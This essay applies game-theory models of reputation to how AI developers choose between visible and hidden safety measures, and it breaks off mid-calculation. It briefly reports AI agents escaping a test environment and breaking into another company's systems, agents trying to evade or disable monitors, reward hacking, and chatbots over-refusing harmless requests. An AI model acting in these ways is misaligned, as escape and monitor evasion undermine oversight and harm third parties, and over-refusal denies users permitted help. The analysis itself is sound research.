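# Reputational incentives and visible but less effective safety measures at AI developers

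## What the claim is and what would make it true

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, take many measures to keep those systems from causing harm. Outsiders can observe some of these measures, such as a chatbot's refusal to answer, a published policy or an announced pause in training, but very little of others, such as routine work on a company's computer security. A developer, or a person who works for one, may therefore have a reason to favour a visible measure even when a hidden one would prevent more harm for the same money. How often anyone acts on that reason is an open question, and there is little direct evidence about AI developers.

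Suppose the head of a safety team has money for one more project. One option is a filter that blocks a new class of dangerous-sounding requests. Journalists will test it, and the launch announcement will mention it. The other is six months of dull security work: giving fewer employees access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), improving logs, and checking outside software more strictly. Nobody will write about that work if it succeeds. Yet a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filter. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* gives a further reason to care about security: if rivals can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer cannot put much effort into safety without risking losing the race. Suppose the lead thinks the security work would prevent more harm but funds the filter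 anyway.

The private reputational payoff is what the lead gains or loses from how other people judge the decision, apart from the decision's actual effects. The team payoff is the result for the group that the decision should serve. The effectiveness gap, G, is the harm reduction that the lead gives up by funding the filter instead of the security work. Let R be the lead's extra reputational gain from the filter, and w the weight that the lead puts on each unit of prevented harm. The lead will fund the filter when R is greater than w × G. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the security work prevents ten units of harm and the filter prevents six, so G is 4. A lead who gives each unit a weight of 2 gives up 8 by choosing the filter, and will still choose it for an extra reputational gain of 9.

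A lead doesn't have to be callous to choose the filter, because it can score higher even when w is high. A lead who knowingly chooses the worse option as protection from blame has made a defensive decision. But the lead may not realize that the filter is worse, because anyone who gains standing from it has a motive to overrate it.

The reputational payoff may go to an employee who wants a promotion, an executive who answers to a board and the press, or a whole company that wants customers, recruits and friendly regulators. The team may be the company, the industry or the public, and the verdict can depend on which is meant. If the filter brings in customers, an employee who chose it for that reason has served the company, but the public may still be worse off. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers harm to the industry from an AI counterpart to Three Mile Island, the nuclear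 accident in which one operator's failure hurt the reputation of all operators. As for employees, *The Perils of Agency* (2026) found that developers of AI agents were more motivated to address risks tied to product success than risks that raised costs or seemed to be somebody else's responsibility. That finding concerns business incentives in general, and reputation is at most part of them.

### Four conditions

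For reputation to produce worse safety choices in this way, four things have to hold:

1. Observers see the measure better than they see the risk it removes.
2. Observers blame a visible failure more than an invisible failure or a forgone benefit.
3. The decision-maker bears the blame but not the full cost of the worse choice.
4. A more effective option exists at similar cost.

Counterterrorism is the classic example of some safety measures being more visible than others. In *Beyond Security Theater*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2009) argued that the best defences against terrorism are investigation, intelligence and emergency response, which are largely invisible. Politicians get little credit for them at election time.

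In AI, the most prominent visible measure is the frontier safety policy, a developer's published rules on which safeguards it will have at each level of AI capability. The first appeared in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the group that introduced the concept, reports that twelve companies had one by December 2025. All twelve policies covered safeguards on deployed models, and eleven covered the security of model weights. A reader of such a policy learns what a company has promised about its security, but much less about how good that security is.

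Outside graders face the same limit. In 2025, the French nonprofit SaferAI scored published policies on 65 criteria, and Meta overtook Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta the year before. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported DeepMind's reply that the exercise left out some of its safety efforts. DeepMind had an obvious interest in saying so, but a grader who works from documents cannot easily rule out such omissions. Even direct tests can miss some of a model's behavior. According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real use.

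The best-known illustration of unequal blame is again Schneier's. In January 2007 Boston police mistook blinking cartoon advertisements for bombs and shut down parts of the city, at a cost of over $1 million. In *CYA Security* (short for "cover your ass"), Schneier attributed the reaction to the blame police would have faced for ignoring a real bomb that looked suspicious. If a strange device with lights and wires had turned out to be a bomb, there would have been inquiries and calls for resignations, whereas nobody would demand to know why the police had missed a backpack full of explosives in a cinema. He gave a similar explanation for why names never leave the American no-fly list. An official who removes a name risks their career, but suffers no consequences when an innocent traveller is inconvenienced. Schneier's interpretation is plausible, but he did not test it. A chatbot's refusal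 of a harmless medical question is similar, since the person who went without an answer seldom makes the news.

Concern for reputation can make people more or less cautious, depending on the circumstances. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025) presents a formal model in which career concerns alone do not make experts excessively cautious, provided that successes and failures are equally visible and the safe option reveals nothing about the expert. In the same model, making failures more visible makes highly regarded experts less cautious.

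The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Decision-makers differ in how much of the harm they bear themselves. A founder with a large shareholding and a sincere fear of catastrophe would suffer more from a bad choice than a manager who will have changed jobs by the time the harm occurs.

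The existence of a better option is the hardest of the four to establish. Sometimes one can calculate how much a measure helps. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) gives the example of the electronic ankle tags that hospitals put on newborns. With about 233 abductions in 22 years and some 4 million American births a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 375,000, and one can use that figure to work out how much protection a tag provides for its price. No comparable figures exist for most AI safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* finds limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of the measures that leading developers have voluntarily adopted. Without some estimate of what the filter and the security work would each prevent, a critic can show that the filter is visible and can suspect the motive, but cannot show that the filter is less effective.

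### Security theatre and safetywashing

Schneier coined the related term "security theater" in the 2003 book *Beyond Fear* and warned readers there "not to minimize its value", as quoted in TechTarget's *What is security theater?*. Schneier's 2007 essay defined the term by purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". The 2009 essay defined it by effect, as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security at all, so a measure can meet either definition without meeting the other.

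Schneier also defended some security theatre. When people feel less safe than they are, as new mothers may when a nurse takes the baby away for a test, a cheap measure that calms them does some good. It also protects the hospital in court, where abduction statistics might not persuade a jury that has seen a mother weeping. The filter in the example above need not be theatre in either sense, since it may stop real attacks and still be the worse use of the money.

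"Safetywashing" is a newer term modelled on "greenwashing", which means making a product look kinder to the environment than it is. Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing* for people who misleadingly present themselves or their projects as more helpful to AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) than they are, though the word may have circulated among AI ethicists some years earlier. Scholl acknowledged that greenwashing often does some good, and that sincere people put up some of the hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels. A later post, *Beware safety-washing*, listed forms the practice might take at an AI company, such as choosing whichever approach to safety is most convenient, or showing off a safety team in the media without giving it much power. It added that the harm goes beyond the false impression, because a company that already enjoys public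 approval has less reason to do the expensive work.

Safetywashing requires a misleading presentation. The safety lead could describe the filter with perfect accuracy and still have chosen it for the wrong reason.

### What the claim leaves out

Deliberate deception is a separate charge, which the law now addresses. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, forbids developers to make "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk. DLA Piper (2025) explains that it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that makes materially false statements about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Truthfully announcing a second-best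 filter would not break this rule. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own practices and government bodies check claims about how well those practices work. Such checks might expose a gap in effectiveness even when a developer's statements are honest.

California, New York and Illinois now all require safety frameworks from developers of the largest models, and Illinois also requires yearly independent audits, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. A company may therefore publish a safety policy because the law requires it, which makes it harder to infer from the policy that the company is concerned about its reputation.

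Spending too little on safety overall is another separate problem. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The provider may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole, because it does not receive the full value of what it spends. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. These results concern the size of the safety budget, while the claim here concerns how the safety lead spends a fixed one. The mix of safety measures could get worse even if a company doubled its safety spending.

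Honest error can lead a developer to the same choice as concern for reputation. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described companies' early safety commitments as a kind of minimum viable product, often vague and thinly justified, to be tried out and revised. On that view, a weak measure in 2024 was a first draft. A reader's reply to *Beware safety washing* argued that nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, whereas a company's carbon emissions can be measured. People might also neglect hidden engineering work simply because they lack the background to know its value. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports and resigned in 2026. Robinson could not recall a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

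Finally, some cautious measures are both visible and the best option available, so a developer that adopts one purely for applause does no harm by it. Motive alone therefore settles little. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei lists safety decisions in which the company gave something up, including strict filtering of biology requests, and points out that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Such a motive would not show whether the filtering works.

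A safety measure that fits the problem poorly does not prove a bad motive. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed rules in response to an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* said the rules would not fix the engineering faults behind the incident, and concluded that preventing a repeat was probably not the main aim. The mismatch may be real, but well-intentioned companies also propose remedies that fail to address the cause. People can also be both sincere and self-interested. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a critic of the companies' market position, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of their views on safety are "very genuinely held".

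### Rewards for speed and for real safety work

A developer can also win admiration, customers and investment by being first, which discourages caution of any sort. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a laboratory race often chose unsafe development even at the highest level of risk to themselves, and those who were behind chose it more often. The paper attributes the appeal of unsafe play to its speed and payoff advantage, so the experiment is evidence about competition more than about reputation.

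By autumn 2026, AI developers could benefit commercially from public caution. Experts in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) said that the two companies' warnings might increase their political influence and their appeal to investors before they sold shares to the public. Anthropic responded that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to a recent pause in training its most advanced models. Poor safety can also damage a company's reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Whether these incentives improve safety depends on how well the people who provide them can tell good safety work from bad.

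*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) made the fullest early case that reputation can support real safety work. Delaney and colleagues expected a reputation for safety to attract talent and customers, and safer systems to protect a company from the damage of a large incident. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, then considered how each line of research would affect a company's reputation, regulatory position and products.

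The largest share of the papers, 39%, dealt with making better use of human feedback in training, which makes chatbots less offensive and more useful. One paper built deliberately misaligned models to study them. Delaney and colleagues expected such work to bring little reputational benefit, unlike "more visible safety measures (e.g., content filtering)", and thought it might even alarm the public. They found no papers on the risks of several AI systems interacting, where it is hard to tell whose system caused a failure.

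That pattern fits the claim, but other parts of the review do not. Nearly a quarter of the papers concerned mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings. Most customers never see this work. Delaney and colleagues suggested that it impresses the technical people whom companies want to hire, or that it reflects Anthropic's particular history. A measure hidden from the public can still be visible to recruits. Published papers are also only the visible part of research, and the review warns that companies may withhold work on resistance to attack to avoid helping attackers.

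The review's counts are also dated. It found no papers on controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers, but predicted that such papers would appear if outside researchers showed the approach was promising. In October 2026, Kumari reports, OpenAI published tests of its monitoring systems against incidents in which advanced agents tried to evade or disable them.

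## Game theory: how concern for reputation can make a well-meaning expert choose worse actions

Economists often treat concern for reputation as useful, because it can make people work hard when nobody is checking on them. The standard account is the career concerns model, which Bengt Holmström proposed in 1982 and set out in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). Career concerns are the incentive to act so that observers think highly of one's ability or motives.

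In the model, a worker's output each year is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the total, and the worker knows no more about their own ability than the employers do. Each year's wage equals the output that employers expect based on past output. A worker who tries harder this year produces more, seems more able and so earns more in later years, even though employers don't pay for effort directly.

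Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, an MIT lecture, derives the size of this incentive. Suppose employers learn as much about a worker's ability from one year's output as they knew at the start. An extra unit of output in the first year then raises the next year's wage by half a unit, but it raises the wage after nine years of work by only a tenth of a unit, because employers have seen much more output by then. Effort is therefore greatest early in a career and fades as employers learn. If ability keeps changing, they never finish learning, and some effort lasts. Employers know how hard someone at that stage will work and allow for it, but the worker still has to make the effort, since a drop in output would look like a lack of ability. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some errors in Holmström's mathematics without changing the results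 qualitatively.

Holmström concluded that career concerns can help or do harm, depending on how closely what raises a person's market value matches what benefits the employer. In the simple model the two match, because more effort always means more output. They can differ when the employer needs the right decision as well as more work.

### Advisers who hide what they know

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their standing in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In their model, "smart" managers receive useful private information about an investment and "dumb" managers receive noise, but none of them knows which type they are.

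The mechanism requires only one adviser. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she must recommend asset A or asset B, and that everyone starts out 80% sure that A will do better. Half of all advisers are smart and have research that is right 90% of the time, while the other half have research that is right only 50% of the time. This adviser's research points to B. Since she may be in the second group, she should still give A a 63% chance.

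Her clients will later see which asset did better. If they assume her recommendation is honest, they will put the chance that she is smart at 64% if she was right and 17% if she was wrong. Recommending A therefore makes her look better on average, whatever her research found. Honesty would be safe for her reputation only if the initial confidence in A were 70% or less.

When both assets pay equally well, recommending A is also best for the client. But suppose B pays three times as much as A if it turns out to be the better one. The client would now want B, but the adviser would still recommend A, because her reputation depends on how often she is right, not on how much was at stake. Someone with weak evidence of an unlikely disaster has the same reason to keep quiet. Their silence also withholds the evidence from everyone who might have combined it with their own.

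In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide one after the other. Scharfstein and Stein believed that the second would copy the first only if smart managers tended to make the same mistakes. Smart agents "observe a piece of the same truth", as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in *Reputational Herding*, so a manager who disagrees with a colleague casts doubt on both of them. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* that the assumption of shared mistakes is unnecessary. Managers with independent information also herd, except in special cases, such as when good and bad outcomes are exactly equally likely at the outset. In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, decision-makers with a high reputation herd less, since they trust their own information more and can better survive a mistake.

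Advisers may also worry about seeming biased. In *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001), an adviser knows the truth and wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, but the decision-maker suspects that she may favour one option regardless of the facts. For example, a minister might ask an engineer whether to build a dam, knowing that some engineers favour every dam. An honest engineer who thinks this dam is a good idea will sound like one of them if she says so. If she cares enough about being believed next time, she will advise against it.

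The minister can work this out too, and then learns little from advice against the dam. In the two-round version that Wolitzky describes, both kinds of adviser care much more about the second round, so the first-round advice carries no information. The honest adviser in *Political Correctness* values her reputation only because she wants her good advice to influence later decisions.

Concern for reputation can also distort advice towards the unpopular answer. Chen and Ishida (2014) found circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the "politically incorrect" position for the sake of their reputation, so blunt advice does not prove that an expert is being honest.

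### The mechanic who does the wrong repair

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) takes this reasoning further. In its model, the expert is a car mechanic whose wish to look good eliminates everything the mechanic and the customers could have gained from each other.

Motorists arrive one at a time, and each comes only once. A motorist can hire the mechanic or leave, and leaving is worth 0 to both of them. If the motorist stays, the mechanic examines the car and learns whether it needs a tune-up or a new engine, which are equally likely. He then does one of the two repairs. The right repair is worth u to the motorist and the wrong one is worth −w, where w is greater than u and both are positive. (The letter w stands here for a customer's loss, not for the safety lead's weight on prevented harm.)

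If u = 1 and w = 2, a mechanic who did the same repair on every car would be right half the time and give motorists an average payoff of −½, so nobody wants to hire a mechanic whose repairs don't depend on the state of the car.

A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, so he gains 1 from a right repair and loses 2 from a wrong one. A bad mechanic replaces the engine every time. Later motorists know which repairs the mechanic has done, but not which repairs the cars needed.

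If there were only one motorist, a good mechanic would do the right repair. If one mechanic in a hundred were bad, the motorist would gain 0.985 on average from hiring a mechanic and would gladly do so.

When a mechanic serves many motorists, each repair also affects his reputation. A bad mechanic never does a tune-up, so a single tune-up proves that he is good. A new engine is a bad sign even when the car needed it, because an honest good mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces all of them. Each new engine therefore doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Starting from one in a hundred, the chance that he is bad rises to 56% after seven new engines in a row and to 72% after eight. In this example, motorists stay away once that chance passes two thirds.

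Suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, all of them worn out. The eighth car also needs a new engine. If he replaces it, he will never see another customer. If he does a tune-up instead, this motorist suffers, but everyone will know he is good, and he can do the right repair for every later customer.

His choice depends on his patience, δ, a number between 0 and 1. It measures how much he values a payoff from the next customer relative to the same payoff from this one. In a long series of customers, the present one then makes up a share 1 − δ of the total and all later ones together make up δ. His payoffs are:

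- New engine: (1 − δ) × u + δ × 0
- Tune-up: (1 − δ) × (−w) + δ × u

The tune-up is at least as good for him as the right repair when δ × u ≥ (1 − δ) × (u + w), which rearranges to δ ≥ (u + w)/(2u + w). For u = 1 and w = 2, this threshold is 3/4, where both repairs are worth 0.25 to him. At a patience of 0.9, the tune-up is worth 0.7 and the right repair 0.1.

The safety lead in the earlier example funded the filter when the reputational gain outweighed the weighted effectiveness gap, and the mechanic makes the same comparison. The wrong repair leaves the motorist 3 units worse off than the right one, because the motorist loses 2 instead of gaining 1. At a patience of 0.9, the future business is worth 9, so the mechanic knowingly does the worse repair. But he gives the customer's interests full weight and values his reputation only because it lets him help later customers, so he isn't protecting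 himself in the ordinary sense.

The harm spreads beyond this one motorist because others can predict what the mechanic will do. Someone who sees seven new engines in a row knows that a good mechanic will now do a tune-up whatever the car needs, and that a bad one will replace the engine whatever it needs. Either approach is worth −½ to the motorist on average, so the motorist stays away. Since a seventh engine replacement would now end the business, a good mechanic who has replaced six in a row will also do a tune-up on the next car regardless, and motorists will foresee that too. The same reasoning applies after five engines, then four, and so on back to the first customer, who never comes in.

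This is the bad reputation effect, in which a good expert's wish not to be mistaken for a bad one can make everyone worse off. Wolitzky states the result in two forms. If customers always hire a mechanic they know is good, and the good mechanic's patience exceeds the threshold, nobody ever hires a mechanic of unknown type. Without that assumption about customers, some may come in, but their gains and the good mechanic's shrink towards zero as he becomes more patient. The result holds even if the share of bad mechanics is tiny. The first form also holds if the bad mechanic is someone who profits from each engine replacement, rather than a robot who always replaces engines.

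Which way reputation distorts an expert's choices depends on what customers suspect. If the bad mechanics were lazy and did only tune-ups, a good mechanic would replace engines that didn't need replacing to show he wasn't one of them. Concern for reputation therefore makes an expert too cautious only where people fear recklessness.

### When the effect occurs

In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) looked for the features that produce the effect in the mechanic's story. They found the effect in a wide class of games, which could describe doctors, stockbrokers and the International Monetary Fund as well as mechanics.

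Customers must be free to stay away, and when they do, the expert loses the chance to show what he would have done. Every action that attracts customers must also carry some risk of looking like the work of a bad expert. Honest repair attracts motorists, for example, but it sometimes means replacing an engine. Finally, the expert must be able to reduce that risk by doing something customers like less, such as giving every car a tune-up.

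For reputation to cause this harm, losing customers must also be the worst thing that can happen to the expert. Ely and colleagues give an example in which customers can impose a harsher penalty than leaving. An expert who tries to look good by departing from the action customers want risks that penalty. Fear of it keeps him honest, so the market survives.

A mechanic might also be able to prove he is good by giving each customer some money along with the repair. A small gift makes no difference, but if the gift is large enough to attract customers by itself, a good mechanic can use it to do this without choosing a worse repair.

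Openness helps if it is complete. Ely and colleagues proved that the effect's conditions never hold when customers can fully observe what the expert does. The mechanic's customers would have to see how he decides between the repairs, not just which one he chooses.

Later motorists might also be able to check whether the repaired cars run. Perfect information about results helps, but slightly imperfect information does not remove the effect. Suppose that the mechanic's diagnosis is wrong one time in ten, and that a car runs only if it got the repair it needed. When an honest good mechanic replaces an engine, the car runs nine times in ten. When a bad mechanic does, it runs half the time, but he replaces twice as many engines. A new engine in a running car therefore still raises the odds that the mechanic is bad, by about 11%, and a new engine in a car that won't start multiplies them by ten.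 A tune-up proves that he is good whether or not the car runs. So a good mechanic who is patient enough still has a reason to avoid replacing engines. The result is for the case where patience becomes very high, so better information could still help a less patient mechanic.

Another remedy is the presence of trusted types, mechanics who always do the right repair regardless of how it affects their reputation. A good mechanic, by contrast, shares his customers' interests but will sacrifice one customer to keep the others. If trusted mechanics are common enough, motorists come in even if they expect the worst from everyone else. The necessary share is (w − u)/(u + w), which is one third for u = 1 and w = 2. A patient good mechanic then does nearly as well as if everyone knew him to be good. He may achieve this by giving the first car a tune-up it does not need, so early customers can still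 be harmed when trusted types save the market.

Having a few trusted mechanics among the good ones does little to prevent the effect. Ely and colleagues found that when trusted and bad types are both rare, the trusted type must be vastly more common than the bad type to prevent it. If trusted types are rare, a good mechanic could still lose his customers by making one more honest engine replacement.

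In one of their examples, a teacher can teach well or badly, and can run the student evaluations honestly or manipulate them. Honest evaluations are good 90% of the time after good teaching and 10% of the time after bad teaching. Manipulated evaluations are always good. If there were only one term, the teacher would teach well and run the evaluations honestly. But if students suspect that some teachers are bad, and new students read past evaluations, a good teacher is tempted to manipulate the evaluations in case good teaching gets a bad result. A teacher who does this no longer has any reason to teach well, and students who realize this do not enrol.

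### How closely an AI developer resembles the mechanic

None of these papers discusses AI developers, so any application to them is an interpretation. The closest parallel is probably a chatbot's response to requests that sound dangerous, some of which are harmless. A conscientious developer wants its model to answer only the harmless ones, while a careless developer lets its model answer them all. A journalist who sees a model explain how a toxin works may not be able to tell which kind of developer made it, but a refusal never looks careless. After several bad headlines, a conscientious developer may therefore train its model to refuse harmless requests too (over-refusal), for the same reason that the mechanic does a tune-up on a car with a dead engine.

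*When is Reputation Bad?* also covers a game in which an expert chooses a point on a scale, and higher points are more likely to produce one of two visible signals. The game meets the conditions for the bad reputation effect exactly when customers would avoid both ends of the scale. This result fits the choice of how strict to make a chatbot's filter well, because a chatbot that refuses everything is useless and many customers would avoid one that helped with anything at all.

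The safety lead who chose a filter over security work resembles the mechanic less closely. As with the mechanic, a good choice can hurt the developer's reputation, because outsiders who see no filter may conclude that the developer is careless, even if it spent the money on better security. But a bad mechanic never does a tune-up, whereas a careless developer can buy a filter if filters are cheap. Having a filter is then weak evidence that a developer is conscientious, so a conscientious developer gains less by choosing one. On this reading, a visible measure distorts choices most when careless developers are unwilling to copy it. A developer can also divide its budget between visible and hidden measures, while the mechanic must choose one repair for each car.

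The mechanic's customers come once and have no interest in those who come later. Individual chatbot users are somewhat similar, since few would accept a worse answer today so that others could learn about the developer. Large business customers, governments and investors, however, deal with a developer for years. Ely and Välimäki found that the losses from reputational concerns can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives, so a developer that depends mainly on such partners should have less reason to choose worse actions to protect its reputation.

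A long relationship may not be enough, though. In *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting*, Deb, Pai and Mitchell study a principal who chooses between a safe option and a risky project that an expert controls. Every expert wants the project to continue, but only a good one can make it worth anything. They found that reputational incentives can be "exceedingly strong" unless both sides settle on extremely inefficient behaviour. They apply the model to experts inside organizations, which might include the head of a research project at an AI company. In the settings they describe, the expert's type determines how often useful private information arrives, so an honest expert may have nothing to show for long stretches.

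**Ability to leave.** Users can switch from one chatbot to another, and a business can often change its supplier. Many of the people a misused model might harm are not customers, so they have no business to withdraw. Regulators can't leave either, but they can fine a developer or restrict what it sells. The argument for the bad reputation effect is weaker where the penalties for visible distortion are harsher than a loss of customers.

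Once motorists stop coming, the mechanic cannot repair his reputation. An AI developer that loses customers can still publish research, submit its models to outside testers and release a new model, so a bad reputation need not be permanent. Customers have not abandoned AI developers, so the complete collapse in the model has not happened, and at least one of its conditions must not hold. The version with many trusted types may be a better guide, since customers in that version come in anyway and a good expert can still be too cautious early on to build a reputation.

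Outsiders see some of the results of a developer's safety measures. They learn of published breaches and harmful answers, but the absence of an attack may be due as much to luck as to good security. Such noisy information would not be enough to stop concern for reputation from leading a very patient developer to choose worse measures.

Concern for reputation may still motivate hidden work. In *Reputation for Quality*, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009) model a firm whose past investments determine the quality of its product. As Wolitzky explains, customers learn about the quality but never see the investments. If they learn mostly through bad news, such as breakdowns, a firm with a good reputation has the most to lose and the strongest reason to invest, while a firm with a poor reputation has little to protect and may stop investing. Computer security seems to fit this pattern, because customers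 usually learn about it when it fails. A respected developer could then have a good reputational reason to do dull security work, if failures come to light soon enough to matter.

The parallel is also weaker when a wrong choice does great harm. With u = 1 and w = 2, a good mechanic does the wrong repair once his patience reaches 0.75. If the loss from a wrong repair, w, is 20, the threshold rises to about 0.95. A developer that fully shares the public's losses would therefore be more willing to give up some usefulness through needless refusals than to neglect a safeguard against catastrophe. One that bears only part of those losses has a lower threshold. It is not known how patient real developers are. The theory also cannot settle whether people behave like the mechanic, though economists have tested the bad reputation effect in the laboratory.

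## Game theory: choosing between safety measures that outsiders can see and those they cannot

Unlike the mechanic, an AI developer can divide its budget among many measures. Governments face a similar choice when they decide how to spend money on preventing terrorism.

### Counterterrorism and elections

Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, models a game between voters, a government and a terrorist organization. The government can spend money on tactic-specific measures, which guard against one method of attack and which voters can observe, and on general measures, which voters cannot observe. Metal detectors at airports are tactic-specific, while an informer inside a terrorist group is a general measure because the informer may help against whatever the group is planning.

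The government wants to be re-elected, but its goals differ from those of voters. It may care less than they do about preventing terrorism, or it may want to use its office for its own gain. Voters can throw out a government that neglects airport security, but they cannot punish one for having too few informers because they do not know how many it has. Electoral pressure therefore leads the government to spend more on observable measures than would be best for society. It overspends especially heavily when it cares little about terrorism or a lot about its own gain. The mechanic, by contrast, did the wrong repair even though he fully shared his customers' interests.

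Bueno de Mesquita finds that overspending on observable measures is particularly severe when terrorists have many tactics to choose from, because they can switch when one is blocked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they can choose among four methods of attack, which would do 10, 9, 8 and 7 units of harm. If the government makes the most harmful method impossible, they will use the next one, and the harm falls only from 10 to 9. An informer who foils a fifth of all plots, whatever the method, reduces the average harm from 10 to 8. If the terrorists had only one method, blocking it would prevent all the harm.

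People who misuse AI can also switch tactics. If a chatbot refuses a request, the user can rephrase it or try another company's model, so a filter against one type of request resembles a tactic-specific measure. But the hidden alternative may also be specific to one tactic. For example, better protection for a model's weights does not stop a customer from misusing the model through the ordinary service. This part of the argument also does not apply to accidents that involve no attacker.

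Bueno de Mesquita finds, surprisingly, that voters can reduce the problem by making re-election more valuable, for example by demanding less from the government on matters other than security. Presumably, a government that values re-election more has more reason to satisfy voters who care about terrorism more than it does. A greater reward for a good reputation therefore does not necessarily lead to worse safety choices.

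Mani and Mukand (2000), in *Democracy and Visibility*, reach a similar conclusion about public services in general. In their model, elections shift government spending towards more visible services, which may explain why governments neglect some essential services despite their large benefits. In the published version (Mani and Mukand, 2007), a service is less visible if it is harder to judge the government's competence at providing it. By this definition, publishing a security budget would not be enough to make security visible, because outsiders still could not tell whether a year without a break-in was due to skill or luck.

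### Rewarding the work that is easy to measure

Employers face the same difficulty when they can measure only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

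In the model, a worker decides how much attention to give each of several tasks, and an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. In the main version, the worker cares only about the total amount of work, not how it is split among tasks. The worker also doesn't mind working up to a point, and so will do some work without a bonus.

The starkest result concerns a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can easily measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not whether he is careful and gives good advice. Suppose the job is worthless without care and advice, and the contractor will happily work eight hours a day. With a fixed fee, he has no preference about how to divide those hours, so he divides them as the homeowner wishes. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes him devote all his time to speed, which makes the job worthless. The best contract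 therefore contains no bonus. Bonuses are usually limited because workers dislike uncertain income, but this result holds even if the contractor does not mind it.

An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for other tasks that compete for the worker's time. If nobody can measure the task, only reducing the other rewards will work. But if doing a measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, a bonus for the measured task can increase work on both. For example, a developer that has to publish a security policy may discover weaknesses while writing it.

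Holmström and Milgrom cite evidence from other researchers that fits the theory. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent agents was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. In fast food, franchise owners paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. According to the theory, strong rewards for sales are safer when the person also owns the business and would suffer from neglecting it. Other explanations are possible, and none of this evidence concerns safety.

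The fixed fee is hard to copy in AI safety because no employer controls how much the press praises a new filter, but a company can ignore publicity when it decides pay and promotions. Holmström and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could give filters to one team and security to another, and judge the security team less by short-term results. That would protect the security engineers' time, but someone would still have to divide the money between the teams, and that person might care about publicity.

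*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory to AI systems, treating the system as the worker and its designer as the employer. The paper is therefore about how AI systems respond to their evaluations, not how developers spend their safety budgets.

### An illustration: dividing a safety budget

The contractor gives up careful work entirely because he has no preference between the tasks. Someone who cares about safety would shift money more gradually. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much this shift might reduce safety.

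A developer has a budget of 10. It spends v on visible measures and h on hidden ones, so v + h = 10. The total harm reduction is:

S = √v + 2√h

The square roots give each measure diminishing returns, so a developer must spend four times as much on a measure to double its effect. For equal spending, hidden measures prevent twice as much harm as visible ones.

At the best split, moving a little money from one use to the other doesn't change harm reduction. An extra unit of visible spending adds 1/(2√v) to harm reduction, and an extra unit of hidden spending adds 1/√h. These are equal when √h = 2√v, or h = 4v. The best split is therefore v = 2 and h = 8, which gives S = √2 + 2√8 = 7.07.

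Now suppose that the decision-maker also receives a private reputational payoff of 3√v. The decision-maker then maximizes:

√v + 2√h + 3√v = 4√v + 2√h

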